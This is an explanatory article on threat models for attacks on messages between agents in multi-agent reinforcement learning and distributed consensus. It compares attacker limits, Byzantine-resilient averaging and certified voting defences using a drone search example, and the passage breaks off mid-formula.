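# Threat models for attacks on messages between agents: partial corruption, unlimited alteration and fabricated messages

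## What is an attack on messages, and what must a threat model state?

A multi-agent system is a group of robots or programs, called agents, that share an environment but make their own decisions. Usually no agent can see everything that matters. A car cannot see around a corner, for example, and a warehouse robot cannot see into the next aisle. Agents therefore send each other messages about what they have detected or what they are about to do. An attacker who can change the messages an agent receives can change how it acts without touching its sensors or motors.

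A threat model states what the attacker can do, what it knows and what it wants. Designers need one because a defence works only against particular attacks. A rule that copes with one absurd message among nine may fail completely when five are absurd.

Much of the research comes from multi-agent reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. According to the survey *Robust and Efficient Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), most methods in this field assume that communication is instantaneous, reliable and unlimited in bandwidth, which is rarely true in real deployments. Errors can also occur without an attacker, for example when a radio fails. But Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022) point out in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* that accidental errors are no worse than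 deliberate ones. A defence against an attacker therefore also covers accidental errors, at least those within the limits it assumes.

### Agents that share what they see

Suppose ten drones are searching a moor, ten kilometres across, for a lost walker. Each drone's camera covers only the patch below it. At each time step, every drone sends a message to each of the other nine, giving its own position and the spot where, on its evidence, the walker most probably is. Each drone therefore receives nine messages per step, and the group sends ninety in total. Every drone then chooses a direction and flies on.

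The usual formal description of such a team is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Decentralised" means that each agent picks its own action, "partially observable" that each sees only part of the situation, and "Markov" that what happens next depends on the present state and the present actions, with no further debt to the past. Standen, Kim and Szabo (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on these systems that appeared in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2025, define it by seven items, which one can write as

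⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, {Yᵢ}, O, R⟩.

I is the set of N agents, and S is the set of possible states (the positions of the drones and the walker). Aᵢ is the set of actions available to agent i, and T gives the next state from the current state and all agents' actions. Yᵢ is the set of agent i's possible observations, and O determines which one it receives. R is the reward, which all agents share.

Messages come on top of this. Sun and colleagues add a set of possible messages and give each agent two policies, a policy being a rule (here usually a neural network) that turns inputs into outputs. One composes the messages that the agent sends. The other chooses its action:

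aᵢ = πᵢ(τᵢ, m₁, …, m_M).

Here τᵢ is the agent's own history of observations and actions, and m₁ to m_M are the messages due to reach it in that step. If every agent sends messages to every other agent, M = N − 1, so M = 9 for each drone. Training adjusts πᵢ to make the expected value of Σₜ γᵗrₜ as high as the method can, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

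In this research, the attacker usually appears after training. The agents learn in a simulator where every message is honest, then use their fixed policies in an environment where some messages are not. A network that has learned to fly towards reported sightings will therefore keep doing so even when the reports are false.

A Dec-POMDP does not include an attacker. Standen and colleagues observe that all its agents share one reward, so none of them can benefit from the team's failure. Anyone modelling an attack therefore has to add the attacker to the model and specify what it may do.

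### Altering, deleting and adding

Distributed computing, the study of how separate computers work together, has a notation for what happens to messages. *Agreement in synchronous networks with ubiquitous faults* (Santoro and Widmayer, 2007) describes each step on the link from one machine to another by a pair (α, β), where α is what the sender sent and β is what the receiver received. Either can be the null symbol Ω, which means that nothing was sent or nothing was received. The communication is sound when α = β, including when both are Ω. When α and β differ, there are three possibilities.

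| Operation | Santoro and Widmayer's term | Pair | On the link from drone 4 to drone 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alteration | corruption | α ≠ β, neither is Ω | Drone 4 reports a sighting at kilometre 2; drone 7 receives "kilometre 9" |
| Deletion | omission | α ≠ Ω, β = Ω | Drone 4 reports a sighting; nothing arrives |
| Addition | addition | α = Ω, β ≠ Ω | Drone 4 sends nothing; drone 7 receives a sighting |

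An attacker that can use all three can turn any pair into any other. Santoro and Widmayer call the result Byzantine behaviour, the name in distributed computing for faults that can take any form. Their theorems concern how many such faults per step a network can tolerate before its members lose the ability to agree.

The table needs no fourth row for delay, because the notation assumes a common clock and every message is due one step after it is sent. A report that arrives one step late counts as a deletion at the step when it was due and, at the next step, as an addition, or as an alteration if it replaces a newer report. The clock also lets drone 7 notice a missing message. Without it, drone 7 could not tell a deleted message from a delayed one.

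The pair records only the outcome on a link. An attacker that jams drone 4's report and transmits another in its place has deleted one message and added one, but the pair is the same as if it had altered the report. A message can be added only on a link that would otherwise be silent, and the drone team has no such link because every link carries a message at every step. An attacker that wants drone 7 to receive more than nine messages has to invent an eleventh drone as the sender, which the notation cannot represent because it covers only links between existing machines.

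### Three things that "fake message" can mean

First, a message can have false content. *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that is told a target is at coordinates (1,1) after it has already searched there and found nothing, and calls this message fake. A teammate did send a message, and the agent did receive one, so only the content is wrong.

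"Fake" can also describe a message that nobody sent, listed in the table as an addition. Santoro and Widmayer include bursts of noise that the receiver takes for a message, but the more important case for them is a message that an outsider transmitted into the system and no *authorised* user sent.

An attacker can also send a message under a false name. It may steal a real agent's name, for example by transmitting from the ground as drone 4, or invent one, for example by transmitting as an eleventh drone that does not exist.

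Either can occur without the other. An attacker could send the walker's true position under drone 4's name, perhaps to gain trust before sending a false message that matters. A drone could also send a false position under its own name. Different checks detect the two. A drone's own camera can sometimes expose false content. A cryptographic signature can show that a message did not come from the drone whose name it carries, but it cannot expose a falsehood signed by the drone that composed it.

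### The channel attacker and the compromised sender

That last case separates two kinds of attacker. A channel attacker interferes with messages in transit while the sender stays honest. A compromised sender is an agent that the attacker controls and that sends false messages under its own valid identity. Sun and colleagues consider both. In their example, an attacker eavesdrops on drones that communicate by radio and changes some of the messages to one victim. They add that even if the channel were strongly encrypted, the attacker could still hack some of the agents and change their messages before they are sent. *Grey-box Adversarial Attack on Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ma and Li, 2023) also assumes malicious agents that the attacker controls.

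Taken literally, the pair notation does not capture a compromised sender. If drone 4 sends a false message and it arrives intact, then α = β, which counts as no fault. To count the attack as a fault, α must stand for the message that an honest drone 4 *would* have sent. This reading is natural enough, since Santoro and Widmayer treat a machine's failure as a special case of communication faults in which all the faults stay on that machine's links.

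An attacker who controls the link between drones 4 and 7 and one who controls drone 4 itself look alike to drone 7, because in both cases a wrong message arrives in drone 4's name. Sun and colleagues can therefore cover both with one limit on the number of wrong messages. But the attacker on the link misleads only one drone, whereas a compromised drone 4 can send nine different false messages in a single step. The right response also differs, since excluding drone 4 is sensible if it is hostile and self-defeating if the fault is in the link. Santoro and Widmayer make this criticism of older models that attribute every fault to a machine. In those models, one lost message is enough to mark the sender or receiver as permanently faulty, so if any machine may occasionally lose a message, the whole system ends up classed as faulty.

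### Perturbing messages and injecting them

Standen and colleagues instead draw their main distinction between changing an existing message and creating a new one. Their survey sorts attacks into five "attack vectors", or means by which the attacker reaches its victim. Two of these use messages. In *communication perturbation*, the attacker intercepts and alters what agents send each other. In *malicious communications*, it composes new messages and sends them to the target. The other three do not work through messages as such: altering an agent's actions, altering its observations, and acting in the environment to confuse it.

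Of the 57 papers in the survey's final set, only two dealt with communication perturbation and two with malicious communications, so the survey's case for separating them rests on argument rather than findings. The survey argues that injecting messages is easier than altering them because the attacker need not intercept anything. Injection should also be easier to defend against, because the message does not come from a trusted source. The survey concedes that the distinction is not always clear. Humans often cannot read the messages that trained agents exchange, so an attacker may not need to keep its changes small. If it replaces a message completely, the attack differs from injection only in the trust that the receiver places in the sender.

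The point about trust seems right for an outsider with a transmitter, but it is much weaker for a compromised sender, and the survey's category includes examples close to the latter. In one of the survey's two papers on malicious communications, Blumenkamp and a co-author trained a cooperative team, froze its policies, and then trained an additional self-interested agent that could send messages to it. The survey does not indicate that the team could tell this agent's messages from the rest. Whether an injected message is easier to handle depends on whether the receiver can check who sent it, and describing the threat only as "malicious messages" leaves that unspecified.

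The distinction between injecting and altering messages can be expressed formally. In a stochastic game, a relative of the Dec-POMDP in which each agent has its own reward, injected messages need no special treatment because they are the actions of one more player. To model changes to someone else's message, Standen and colleagues have to add a function between what the environment delivers and what the agent receives. Its parameters are magnitude, scope (which elements it changes) and tempo (when it acts).

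### What a threat model has to settle

Put together, these distinctions give a list of questions.

- Which operations can the attacker perform, and does it sit on the channel or inside a sender?
- How many messages can it reach, and whose? Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026), in *Finding the Weakest Link*, separate attacks on messages to a single victim from attacks on broadcasts that every agent receives.
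- How large a change can it make? Some authors put a ceiling on the distance between the original message and the altered one. Others put none.
- What does it know? A white-box attacker knows the victim's policy and a black-box attacker does not. The 2023 survey adds attacks that use no information about the victim whatever.
- At which moments does it strike: at every step, at random ones, or at steps that it picks?
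- To what end? It may want any change in the victim's behaviour, one particular action, a particular state of the world, or a lower reward for the team.

Experiments in *Finding the Weakest Link* suggest that the attacker's aim can greatly affect how much damage an attack does. In one, three predators hunt six prey, and the attacker alters messages to one predator at a time in roughly three quarters of the steps. The team scored 35.6 without an attack. An attacker that only tried to make the victim depart from its intended action reduced the score to 26.7. Another attacker, with the same limit on its changes, pushed the victim towards the actions that the victim itself rated worst, and reduced the score to 17.1. A trained agent often has several decent options, so switching it from one to another does the team little harm. The size of the effect depends on the task, since the two attacks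 were about equally effective in a version of the game with fewer possible moves. Defenders may not know the attacker's aim, and *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries* (Kazari and Dán, 2026) builds its model around a continuous range of possible objectives.

### One sentence from the literature

Yu and colleagues propose a defence in which each agent gives less weight to messages that fit badly with what it already knows. They introduce it by writing that attackers are "only allowed to modify a part of the messages ...", which is a short and fairly typical threat model.

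"Modify" means that the attacker can alter messages but cannot delete or add them. "A part" implies a limit on how many messages the attacker reaches but doesn't specify it. The paper later gives the attacker a probability p of changing each message. This fixes the average number of changed messages, but most of a drone's nine messages could still, by chance, be false in a single step.

"Unlimited" means that there is no bound on the distance between the original and the altered message, though the message format can still limit the alteration. In the system that Yu and colleagues train, every component of a genuine message lies between −1 and 1, so an alteration that respects this format can shift a component by at most 2. How much the format matters depends on what the receiver does with the messages. Sun and colleagues mention a victim that moves according to the average of the positions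 it receives. Suppose all nine reports place the walker at kilometre 2 and the attacker alters one of them. If the format allows only positions on the moor, the attacker can do no worse than write 10, which moves the average to about 2.9. With a format that allows any number, the attacker can write 92 and move the average to kilometre 12, which is off the moor.

The sentence does not specify the attacker's knowledge, timing or purpose, so the reader has to find them in the rest of the paper. The attacks range from random replacement by an attacker with no information to calculated changes by one with full knowledge of the agents. Every message at every step has the same probability p of being attacked. The attacker wants either to make the victim's best action less likely or to push the victim's choices as far as possible from what they would have been without the attack.

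The defence relies heavily on the agents' own observations staying intact, an assumption the sentence does not state. An attacker that could also tamper with drone 7's camera would corrupt the evidence drone 7 uses to check its messages. Real attackers need no permission, so "allowed" reflects a choice about which attackers to study, although the paper presents it as a feature of the field. Standen and colleagues, working on the same kind of system two years later, limited the size of each change.

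## How many messages can the attacker touch, and how are they counted?

Researchers who assume that an attacker can reach only some of the messages define that limit in different ways. Some limit how many altered messages any one agent receives in a step, while others assume that every message has the same chance of being altered. Others assume a single hostile sender, or an attacker that controls a certain share of all traffic. When agents receive messages only from their neighbours, researchers usually limit the number of hostile agents, either in the whole network or among any one agent's neighbours.

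The table applies these limits to the ten drones on the moor. Each drone receives nine messages per step, which makes ninety in total.

| Limit on the attacker | Most false messages one drone can receive in a step | Most false messages across the team in a step |
|---|---|---|
| 4 altered messages per receiver per step | 4 of 9 | 40 of 90 |
| Probability 0.3 of altering each message | 9 of 9 (average 2.7) | 90 of 90 (average 27) |
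| One hostile sender | 1 of 9 | 9 of 90 |
| 10% of all traffic | 9 of 9 | 9 of 90 |
| 2 hostile drones in the network | 2 of 9 | 18 of 90 |

The limit of four follows from Sun and colleagues' assumption that C < (N − 1)/2. This limit applies to each receiver separately, so the attacker can alter 44% of the traffic while every drone still gets five genuine messages. An attacker limited to 10% of total traffic can alter only nine messages, but if all nine are addressed to drone 7, that drone receives nothing genuine. A limit on total traffic alone guarantees every drone a majority of genuine messages only if the attacker can alter at most four of the ninety messages.

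A hostile sender also accounts for nine of ninety messages, but they go to nine different drones, and each of those drones has eight genuine messages to compare with the false one.

A limit on total traffic therefore also needs a condition on where the alterations fall. Schmid, Weiss and Keidar's *Impossibility Results and Lower Bounds for Consensus under Link Failures* allows a constant share of all links to fail in every round, but caps the failures separately for the links into each agent and the links out of it. The incoming cap protects drone 7 from losing all nine messages, and the outgoing cap stops a single drone's messages from going wrong at every receiver at once, which matters when the whole team has to agree.

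### A limit that holds only on average

Yu and colleagues set no maximum per step, only the probability p of altering each message, which they fix at 0.3 in one set of experiments. If the alterations are independent, the chance that exactly k of a drone's nine messages are false is

P(k) = C(9, k) × 0.3ᵏ × 0.7⁹⁻ᵏ,

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k messages from nine. The average is 2.7 false messages. But a drone receives more than two in about 54% of steps, and five or more, a majority, in about 10%. Over 50 independent steps, the chance that it faces a false majority at least once is 1 − 0.901⁵⁰, or about 99%. A defence that needs a genuine majority at every step will almost certainly meet a step without one.

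This affects how to read comparisons between defences. Yu and colleagues trained teams of five, in which an agent receives up to four messages per step. Sun and colleagues' defence, which takes a vote over subsets of the messages, assumes that at most one of four messages is altered. At p = 0.3, two or more of the four are false in about 35% of steps. Yu and colleagues tested this defence at several values of p, and at any value above zero some steps may fall outside its assumption. Failures in those steps are worth knowing about, but they do not contradict the defence's guarantee.

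Whether the attacker alters single links or whole broadcasts also matters. If it alters each of the ninety links independently, at least one of the ten drones faces a false majority in about 65% of steps. If it alters broadcasts, so that all receivers get the same false version, this happens in only about 15% of steps, but then at least five drones face a false majority together. Each drone's risk is 10% in both cases. Yu and colleagues' formulas fit the broadcast reading better, because their attacker picks one altered version of an agent's message to do the most total harm to all the other agents.

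Larger teams are much safer if alterations are independent. With a hundred drones, each receives 99 messages, and at p = 0.3 a majority of them is false in fewer than 2 steps in 100,000. Schmid and colleagues analyse how likely various assumptions about link failures are to hold when links fail independently. As the number of agents grows, that probability approaches 1 for their own model, which caps failures per sender and per receiver, and 0 for the other models they survey. The same kind of calculation supports Santoro and Widmayer's objection to counts that blame agents for failures on their links. At p = 0.3, all nine of a drone's outgoing messages arrive intact only 4% of the time, so a count that calls a drone faulty whenever one of them goes wrong would class 96% of drones as faulty in a typical step.

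### Fixed and moving corruption

None of this settles whether the attacker must keep to the same senders from one step to the next. Biely, Charron-Bost and colleagues (2007), in *Tolerating Corrupted Communication*, describe the difference with sets. They study consensus, in which every agent starts with a value and all must settle irrevocably on a single one. Every agent follows its algorithm correctly, and only messages go wrong. For agent p in round r, they define

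- HO(p, r), the "heard-of" set: the agents from which p receives a message;
- SHO(p, r), the "safe heard-of" set: the agents whose message reaches p exactly as the algorithm prescribes;
- AHO(p, r), the altered heard-of set: the members of HO(p, r) that are not in SHO(p, r).

An agent's message to itself counts too, so each of ten drones should receive ten messages. Suppose drone 2's message to drone 7 is lost and drone 4's arrives altered. Then HO(7, r) has nine members, SHO(7, r) has eight, and AHO(7, r) contains only drone 4. Drone 7 can determine HO(7, r) from the messages it receives, but it cannot determine SHO(7, r) or AHO(7, r).

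These sets give two ways to limit the attacker to a number α. Let AS be the set of all agents from which *any* agent *ever* receives an altered message. The permanent limit is

|AS| ≤ α,

and the limit per round and receiver is

|AHO(p, r)| ≤ α for every agent p and every round r.

When α = 1, the permanent limit means that all altered messages in the mission come from one drone. Under the limit per round and receiver, drone 7 may get a false message from drone 4 while drone 8 gets one from drone 5, and the sources may change in the next round. All ten drones can therefore enter AS in a single round.

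Every attack that satisfies the permanent limit also satisfies the limit per round and receiver, because AHO(p, r) is always part of AS. The reverse does not hold, so the limit per round and receiver is the weaker assumption, and a defence that works under it covers more attacks.

In *Tolerating Permanent and Transient Value Faults*, Milosevic, Hutle and Schiper call the two cases static and dynamic faults. If corruption is fixed, a false message from drone 4 gives the receiver good reason to distrust that drone's next message, but if corruption moves, the next false message may just as well come from a drone whose earlier messages were all correct.

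### Thresholds for agreement

The simpler of Biely and colleagues' two algorithms, A_{T,E}, uses two thresholds. In each round every agent sends its current value to everyone. An agent that receives more than T messages adopts the value it received most often, taking the smallest if there is a tie. If it received more than E copies of the same value, it decides on that value. The algorithm works under these conditions:

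n > E and n > T ≥ 2(n + 2α − E).

E has to be large enough that two agents cannot decide differently in the same round. If an agent decides on v after receiving more than E copies of it, at most α of those copies were altered, so more than E − α agents really sent v. Likewise, if another agent decides on v′, more than E − α agents really sent v′. No agent sends both values, so there must be more than 2(E − α) senders in total. The conditions above imply that E ≥ n/2 + α, which would make this more than n agents, which is impossible.

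The threshold T protects a decision after it is made. When an agent decides on v, fewer than n − E + α agents have sent anything else. Alterations can add up to α more wrong values at any receiver, so each agent receives fewer than n − E + 2α values other than v. If T is at least 2(n − E + 2α), an agent that receives more than T messages will find v in the majority and adopt it.

E must be below n, so the conditions require T to be above 4α. T must also be below n, so α must be less than n/4. With ten drones, this means the attacker may alter at most two messages per receiver. For α = 1, T = E = 8 meets the conditions, so a drone updates its value when it has at least nine messages and decides when at least nine agree. For α = 2, E must be above 9, so a drone can decide only when it receives ten identical messages. An attacker that alters two messages to every drone in every round can then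 stop the team from ever deciding, but it cannot make two drones decide differently.

Biely and colleagues set separate requirements for safety and liveness. *Safety*, here the absence of conflicting decisions, needs only the limit α. *Liveness*, here the certainty of eventually deciding, needs better rounds from time to time. In some rounds, more than E − α agents must receive the same set of more than T messages, all unaltered. Each agent must also repeatedly have rounds in which it receives more than E unaltered messages.

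This separation explains an apparent contradiction with Santoro and Widmayer, who proved that ⌊n/2⌋ altered messages per round can make agreement impossible. With ten drones, five altered messages can be enough, yet A_{T,E} stays safe with twenty, two at each receiver. In Santoro and Widmayer's attack, all five alterations affect messages from one sender, and the sender changes from round to round. No drone receives more than one altered message per round, so a limit per receiver does not exclude the attack. A_{T,E} avoids the impossibility result only because it may wait for better rounds. Schmid and colleagues' limit on outgoing failures can exclude this attack directly.

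Waiting for alteration-free rounds does not help against a sender whose messages are always false. If everyone receives an altered message from drone 4 in every round, the attack satisfies both the permanent limit and the limit per round and receiver with α = 1, but no round is free of alterations. Milosevic and colleagues identify this problem and offer algorithms that solve it. These algorithms need only recurring stretches of rounds in which the messages of at least n − f agents reach everyone correctly, so the messages of up to f senders may be false in every round.

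Biely and colleagues' other algorithm, U_{T,E,α}, adds a voting round, in which an agent votes for a value only if it has just received more than T copies of it. They state that it tolerates α < n/2, and up to n²/2 altered messages per round, compared with n²/4 for A_{T,E}. This seems to conflict with the safety condition in the same paper. The algorithm needs T ≥ n/2 + α, and the safety condition requires every agent to receive more than T unaltered messages in every round, so fewer than n/2 − α of the messages to each agent can be altered. With ten drones and α = 4, T is at least 9, so all ten messages to each drone must arrive unaltered. Even at α = 2, the best case for ten drones, the two conditions together allow only two altered messages per receiver, which is no better than A_{T,E}. The n/2 limit seems to apply to the parameter α, rather than to the number of alterations that the algorithm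 tolerates.

### Hostile neighbours

Biely and colleagues assume that every agent can send to every other. Drones spread over a large moor may be out of radio range of most of the team, and then a limit on hostile agents can apply to the team or to each neighbourhood. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, define three versions:

- F-total: the network contains at most F hostile agents.
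- F-local: every honest agent has at most F hostile neighbours.
- f-fraction local: at most a fraction f of every honest agent's neighbours are hostile.

If everyone hears from everyone, F-total and F-local are the same. In a sparse network they can differ greatly. Suppose fifty drones form a circle, each hears from the two on either side, and every fifth one is hostile. No honest drone has more than one hostile neighbour, so the arrangement is 1-local, although ten drones are hostile. The fractional version suits networks in which some agents have many more neighbours than others. These definitions are still in use, for example in *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025).

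In LeBlanc and colleagues' setting, each agent holds a number, and the agents try to reach a common value by repeated averaging. That value must lie within the range of the honest agents' starting values. Plain averaging fails here because a single agent that never changes its number can draw all the others to it.

Their rule, W-MSR (Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced), removes extreme values before averaging. Of its neighbours' values, an agent discards the F highest that are above its own and the F lowest that are below its own. If there are fewer than F on one side, it discards all of them. It then averages the remaining values with its own. Older rules of this family always discard the F highest and F lowest values, even if one of these is the agent's own, the one value it knows to be honest.

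Suppose that F = 1 and that drone 7 believes the walker is at kilometre 4. Its five neighbours report 2, 3, 5, 6 and 10, and the 10 is false. Drone 7 discards the 10 and the 2. With equal weights, its new value is

(4 + 3 + 5 + 6) / 4 = 4.5.

The plain average of all six values would be 5. If the message format allowed a false report of 94, the plain average would be 19, while W-MSR would still give 4.5.

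The attacker does have some influence. With only the four genuine reports, drone 7 would have discarded the 2 and the 6 and stayed at 4. A false report of 0 would have moved it to 3.5. W-MSR keeps honest values within their original range, but a patient attacker can steer the team to any value in that range by starting there and refusing to move. LeBlanc and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their simulation of fourteen agents, where the most connected agent is hostile. That agent pushed the others out of their original range under plain averaging but could not do so under W-MSR.

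### How well connected the network must be

An agent that discards extreme values without knowing which are false will also discard good information. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with eight agents in two groups of four. Each agent hears from everyone in its own group and from two agents in the other. One group starts at the value a and the other at b. With F = 2, every agent discards both values from the other group as extreme, so no agent ever changes its value and the groups never agree, even though no agent is hostile.

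The usual measure of connection does not reveal this problem, since splitting the network would require removing five of the eight agents. LeBlanc and colleagues therefore introduce another measure. A network is *r-robust* if, for any two non-empty groups with no member in common, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside that group. An agent with the highest value in the network discards at most F of the values below its own, so if F + 1 neighbours outside its group have lower values, it keeps at least one of those values.

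Hostile agents raise the requirement because they may occupy those well-connected positions. For the F-total limit, LeBlanc and colleagues prove that W-MSR succeeds if and only if the network is (F + 1, F + 1)-robust. Roughly, any two such groups must together contain at least F + 1 agents with F + 1 outside neighbours each, so that F hostile agents cannot fill all of these positions. It also suffices if every member of one group has that many outside neighbours. For the F-local limit, (2F + 1)-robustness is enough because, of 2F + 1 outside values, the agent may discard F and another F may be false, which leaves one genuine value.

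These conditions apply to hostile agents that send the same value to all their neighbours. LeBlanc and colleagues call these agents "malicious" and reserve "Byzantine" for agents that can also send different values to different neighbours. Against Byzantine agents, the links among the honest agents must form an (F + 1)-robust network by themselves.

If all ten drones hear from one another, the network is 5-robust, the highest possible for ten agents, and W-MSR can tolerate four malicious drones. It can tolerate only three Byzantine drones, because they can tell different lies to different neighbours. With three, the seven honest drones form a 4-robust network, which is just enough. With four, the six honest drones form only a 3-robust network, and W-MSR would need a 5-robust one.

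Designers may have trouble using these results. According to *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022), checking whether a given network is (r, s)-robust is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast for all large networks. *Competition-Based Resilience in Distributed Quadratic Optimization* (2022) adds that the network may be fixed and not robust enough, and that W-MSR needs an estimate of the number of malicious agents. If F is too low, false values get through. If it is too high, agents discard so many values that they may not agree even without an attacker, as in the example with two groups of four.

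### What justifies a limit

Sun and colleagues give three reasons for assuming that the attacker alters fewer than half of a victim's messages. Taking over each channel requires resources, an attacker that altered a majority would probably attract notice, and hardware failures usually affect only a limited fraction of communications.

The argument from cost supports a limit on the total number of channels the attacker can take over. An attacker who can take over nine channels has every reason to choose nine that lead to the same drone. Cost therefore justifies the limit of four per drone only if the attacker cannot take over five of the ninety channels. The argument also assumes that the attacker must take over channels one at a time. But Biely and colleagues list an error at the receiver among the possible causes of a wrong message, along with errors at the sender and on the link, so a single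 break-in at drone 7's radio could falsify all nine of its incoming messages.

The limit on how many messages the attacker can touch has to hold from the first step, but detecting an attack takes time. An attacker who needs only one false majority to crash a drone may not care about being detected afterwards.

Hardware failures can also cluster. Schmid and colleagues mention receivers whose buffers overflow, which can make one agent lose many messages at once. They suggest counting an agent as faulty, and leaving it out of the guarantee, if failures on its links exceed the caps. This is reasonable when the aim is agreement among the other agents, but it doesn't help the excluded agent, which is the one a defence of a single victim is supposed to protect.

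The reassuring figures for large teams also depend on each message being altered independently. Suppose instead that an attacker exploits a weakness that all the drones share, and that the attack succeeds in 30% of steps and alters every message in those steps. The average number of false messages is the same as when each message is altered independently with probability 0.3. With independent alterations, a drone with nine messages faces a false majority in 10% of steps, and a drone with 99 messages in fewer than 2 in 100,000. With the shared weakness, both face a false majority in 30% of steps, so adding drones to the team gives no protection against this attacker.

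Shared weaknesses are easy to introduce. Ten drones of the same model probably run the same radio software, so a flaw that gives an attacker control of one may also give it control of the other nine. Yu and colleagues' agents all use the same network parameters, which speeds up training. As a result, a false message that misleads one agent will probably mislead any other in the same situation, although sharing parameters does not let an attacker alter more messages.

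Cryptography can create a shared weakness too. Biely and colleagues note that signatures can turn altered messages into deleted ones, because the receiver rejects any message that fails the check. α then covers only the alterations that pass, which designers usually assume are negligibly rare. But if all ten drones sign with the same key, an attacker that steals it from one drone can forge messages from all the others. If each drone had its own key, the attacker would have to steal them one by one, as the argument from cost assumes.

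## Why do many guarantees require an honest majority of messages?

Sun and colleagues assume, for practical reasons, that the attacker alters fewer than half of the messages a victim receives in a step. There is also a mathematical reason for this limit. If the attacker can replace half of the messages at will, no rule that depends only on the messages can be right in every situation.

Suppose the walker is at kilometre 2 and all nine of drone 7's teammates report it, but the attacker changes the messages from drones 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10 to "kilometre 9". Now suppose the walker is at kilometre 9 and all nine teammates report it, but the attacker changes the messages from drones 1 to 4 to "kilometre 2". In both cases, drone 7 receives the same four reports of kilometre 2 and the same five of kilometre 9, with the same names on them. Any rule for choosing a destination from these messages gives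 the same result in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one of them.

Choosing at random does not help. Drone 7's probabilities of choosing kilometre 2 and kilometre 9 add up to at most 1, so in at least one of the two situations it is right no more than half the time. Remembering earlier messages does not help either, because the attacker may have altered the same drones' messages since the start of the mission. If drone 7 knows that walkers rarely get as far as kilometre 9, then kilometre 2 is more likely to be right, but it is not guaranteed to be.

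The attacker alters five messages in one situation and four in the other, so it needs C = 5. If drone 7 received only eight messages, C = 4 would be enough for the attack. With nine messages and C = 4, the true position always appears in at least five, so a majority vote finds it. The vote works only if every honest teammate knows where the walker is. The honest majority must also exist at every step, so a limit on the average number of false messages is not enough.

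### Voting over small groups of messages

Counting reports is easy when each message names a place. A trained policy usually takes all nine messages as one input and produces a single movement, so there are no separate answers to count, and one absurd message may change the movement completely. Ablated Message Ensemble (AME) makes voting possible by running the policy many times on small groups of messages. The method dates from 2022, and *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning Against Adversarial Multi-Agent Communication* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2023), presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations, describes it with the same limit on the attacker.

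The agent trains without an attacker. At each step it sees only k of its messages, picked at random, and learns a policy π̂ that chooses an action from those k messages and the agent's own history. Any reinforcement-learning algorithm can train the policy.

In deployment, the agent runs π̂ on every possible group of k messages. Nine messages form 36 pairs, so with k = 2 it runs π̂ 36 times per step. If the agent chooses from a list of actions, such as eight directions and staying put, it takes the action with the most votes. If an action consists of continuous quantities, such as acceleration along two axes, the agent takes the median of the 36 values on each axis. Sun and colleagues expect this to work because honest messages usually overlap, so different pairs of them should produce similar actions.

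Suppose that C = 2 of the nine messages are false. The seven genuine messages form 21 pairs. The other 15 pairs contain at least one false message, and in the worst case the attacker controls all 15 votes. An action with 16 or more votes must therefore have at least one vote from a pair of genuine messages, although drone 7 cannot tell which pair that is. For M messages, the condition is

u_max > (M choose k) − (M − C choose k),

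where u_max is the number of votes for the winning action and the right-hand side counts the groups that contain a false message. If the condition holds, the certificate states that π̂ would also choose the winning action from some group of k genuine messages.

A median has no vote count to check. For continuous actions, the condition is that groups of genuine messages outnumber the rest:

(M − C choose k) > ½ × (M choose k).

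When 21 of the 36 pairs are clean, clean pairs are the majority. The median cannot be higher than every value from a clean pair, because more than half of all the values would then lie below it. For the same reason, it cannot be lower than every clean value. Each component of the action therefore lies between the lowest and highest values from clean pairs.

Designers can check the continuous condition before the mission, since it depends only on M, C and k. The discrete condition depends on the votes, so the agent has to check it at every step.

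For nine messages, the continuous condition allows these group sizes:

| False messages (C) | Largest k allowed | Clean groups | Votes that would certify a discrete action at this k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 70 of 126 | 57 of 126 |
| 2 | 2 | 21 of 36 | 16 of 36 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 of 9 | 5 of 9 |

Larger groups are more likely to include a false message. With C = 2 and k = 3, only 35 of the 84 groups are clean, so the condition fails. At C = 4 the policy has to work with one message at a time, and at C = 5 even that fails because only four of the nine messages are genuine.

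A policy that works with single messages (k = 1) can never combine information from different messages. If each drone could report only the compass bearing of a shout, for example, drone 7 would need two bearings to locate the walker.

For large teams, the problem is instead the number of groups to vote over. With a hundred drones and ten false messages, the largest k allowed is 6, and 99 messages form more than a billion groups of six. Sun and colleagues therefore offer a version that votes over D randomly chosen groups, but its guarantee holds only with some probability. For nine messages with C = 2 and k = 2, that probability is 58% per step if D = 1 and 66% if D = 5. They criticise an earlier defence for image classifiers because a guarantee that holds with some probability at each step weakens over a long run. The same objection applies to their own version when D is small.

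### What the certificates imply for reward

An action that some clean group would suggest is useful only if it leads to good results. For discrete actions, Sun and colleagues prove that if the winning action passes the test at every step, the total reward under attack is at least the lowest total that π̂ could get from random groups of genuine messages with no attacker present. This holds because some clean group would have led π̂ to each action the agent takes, so the whole run could also have happened without an attack.

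However, the lowest total may be very low. Sun and colleagues suggest estimating it by running π̂ during training. With 36 pairs to choose from at each step, a 50-step run has more than 10⁷⁷ possible sequences, and training can sample only a tiny fraction of them. The lowest total seen in training can't be below the true minimum and may be far above it.

For continuous actions, the result limits the loss:

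value under attack ≥ value of π̂ without an attack − (ε_R + γ V_max ε_P) / (1 − γ).

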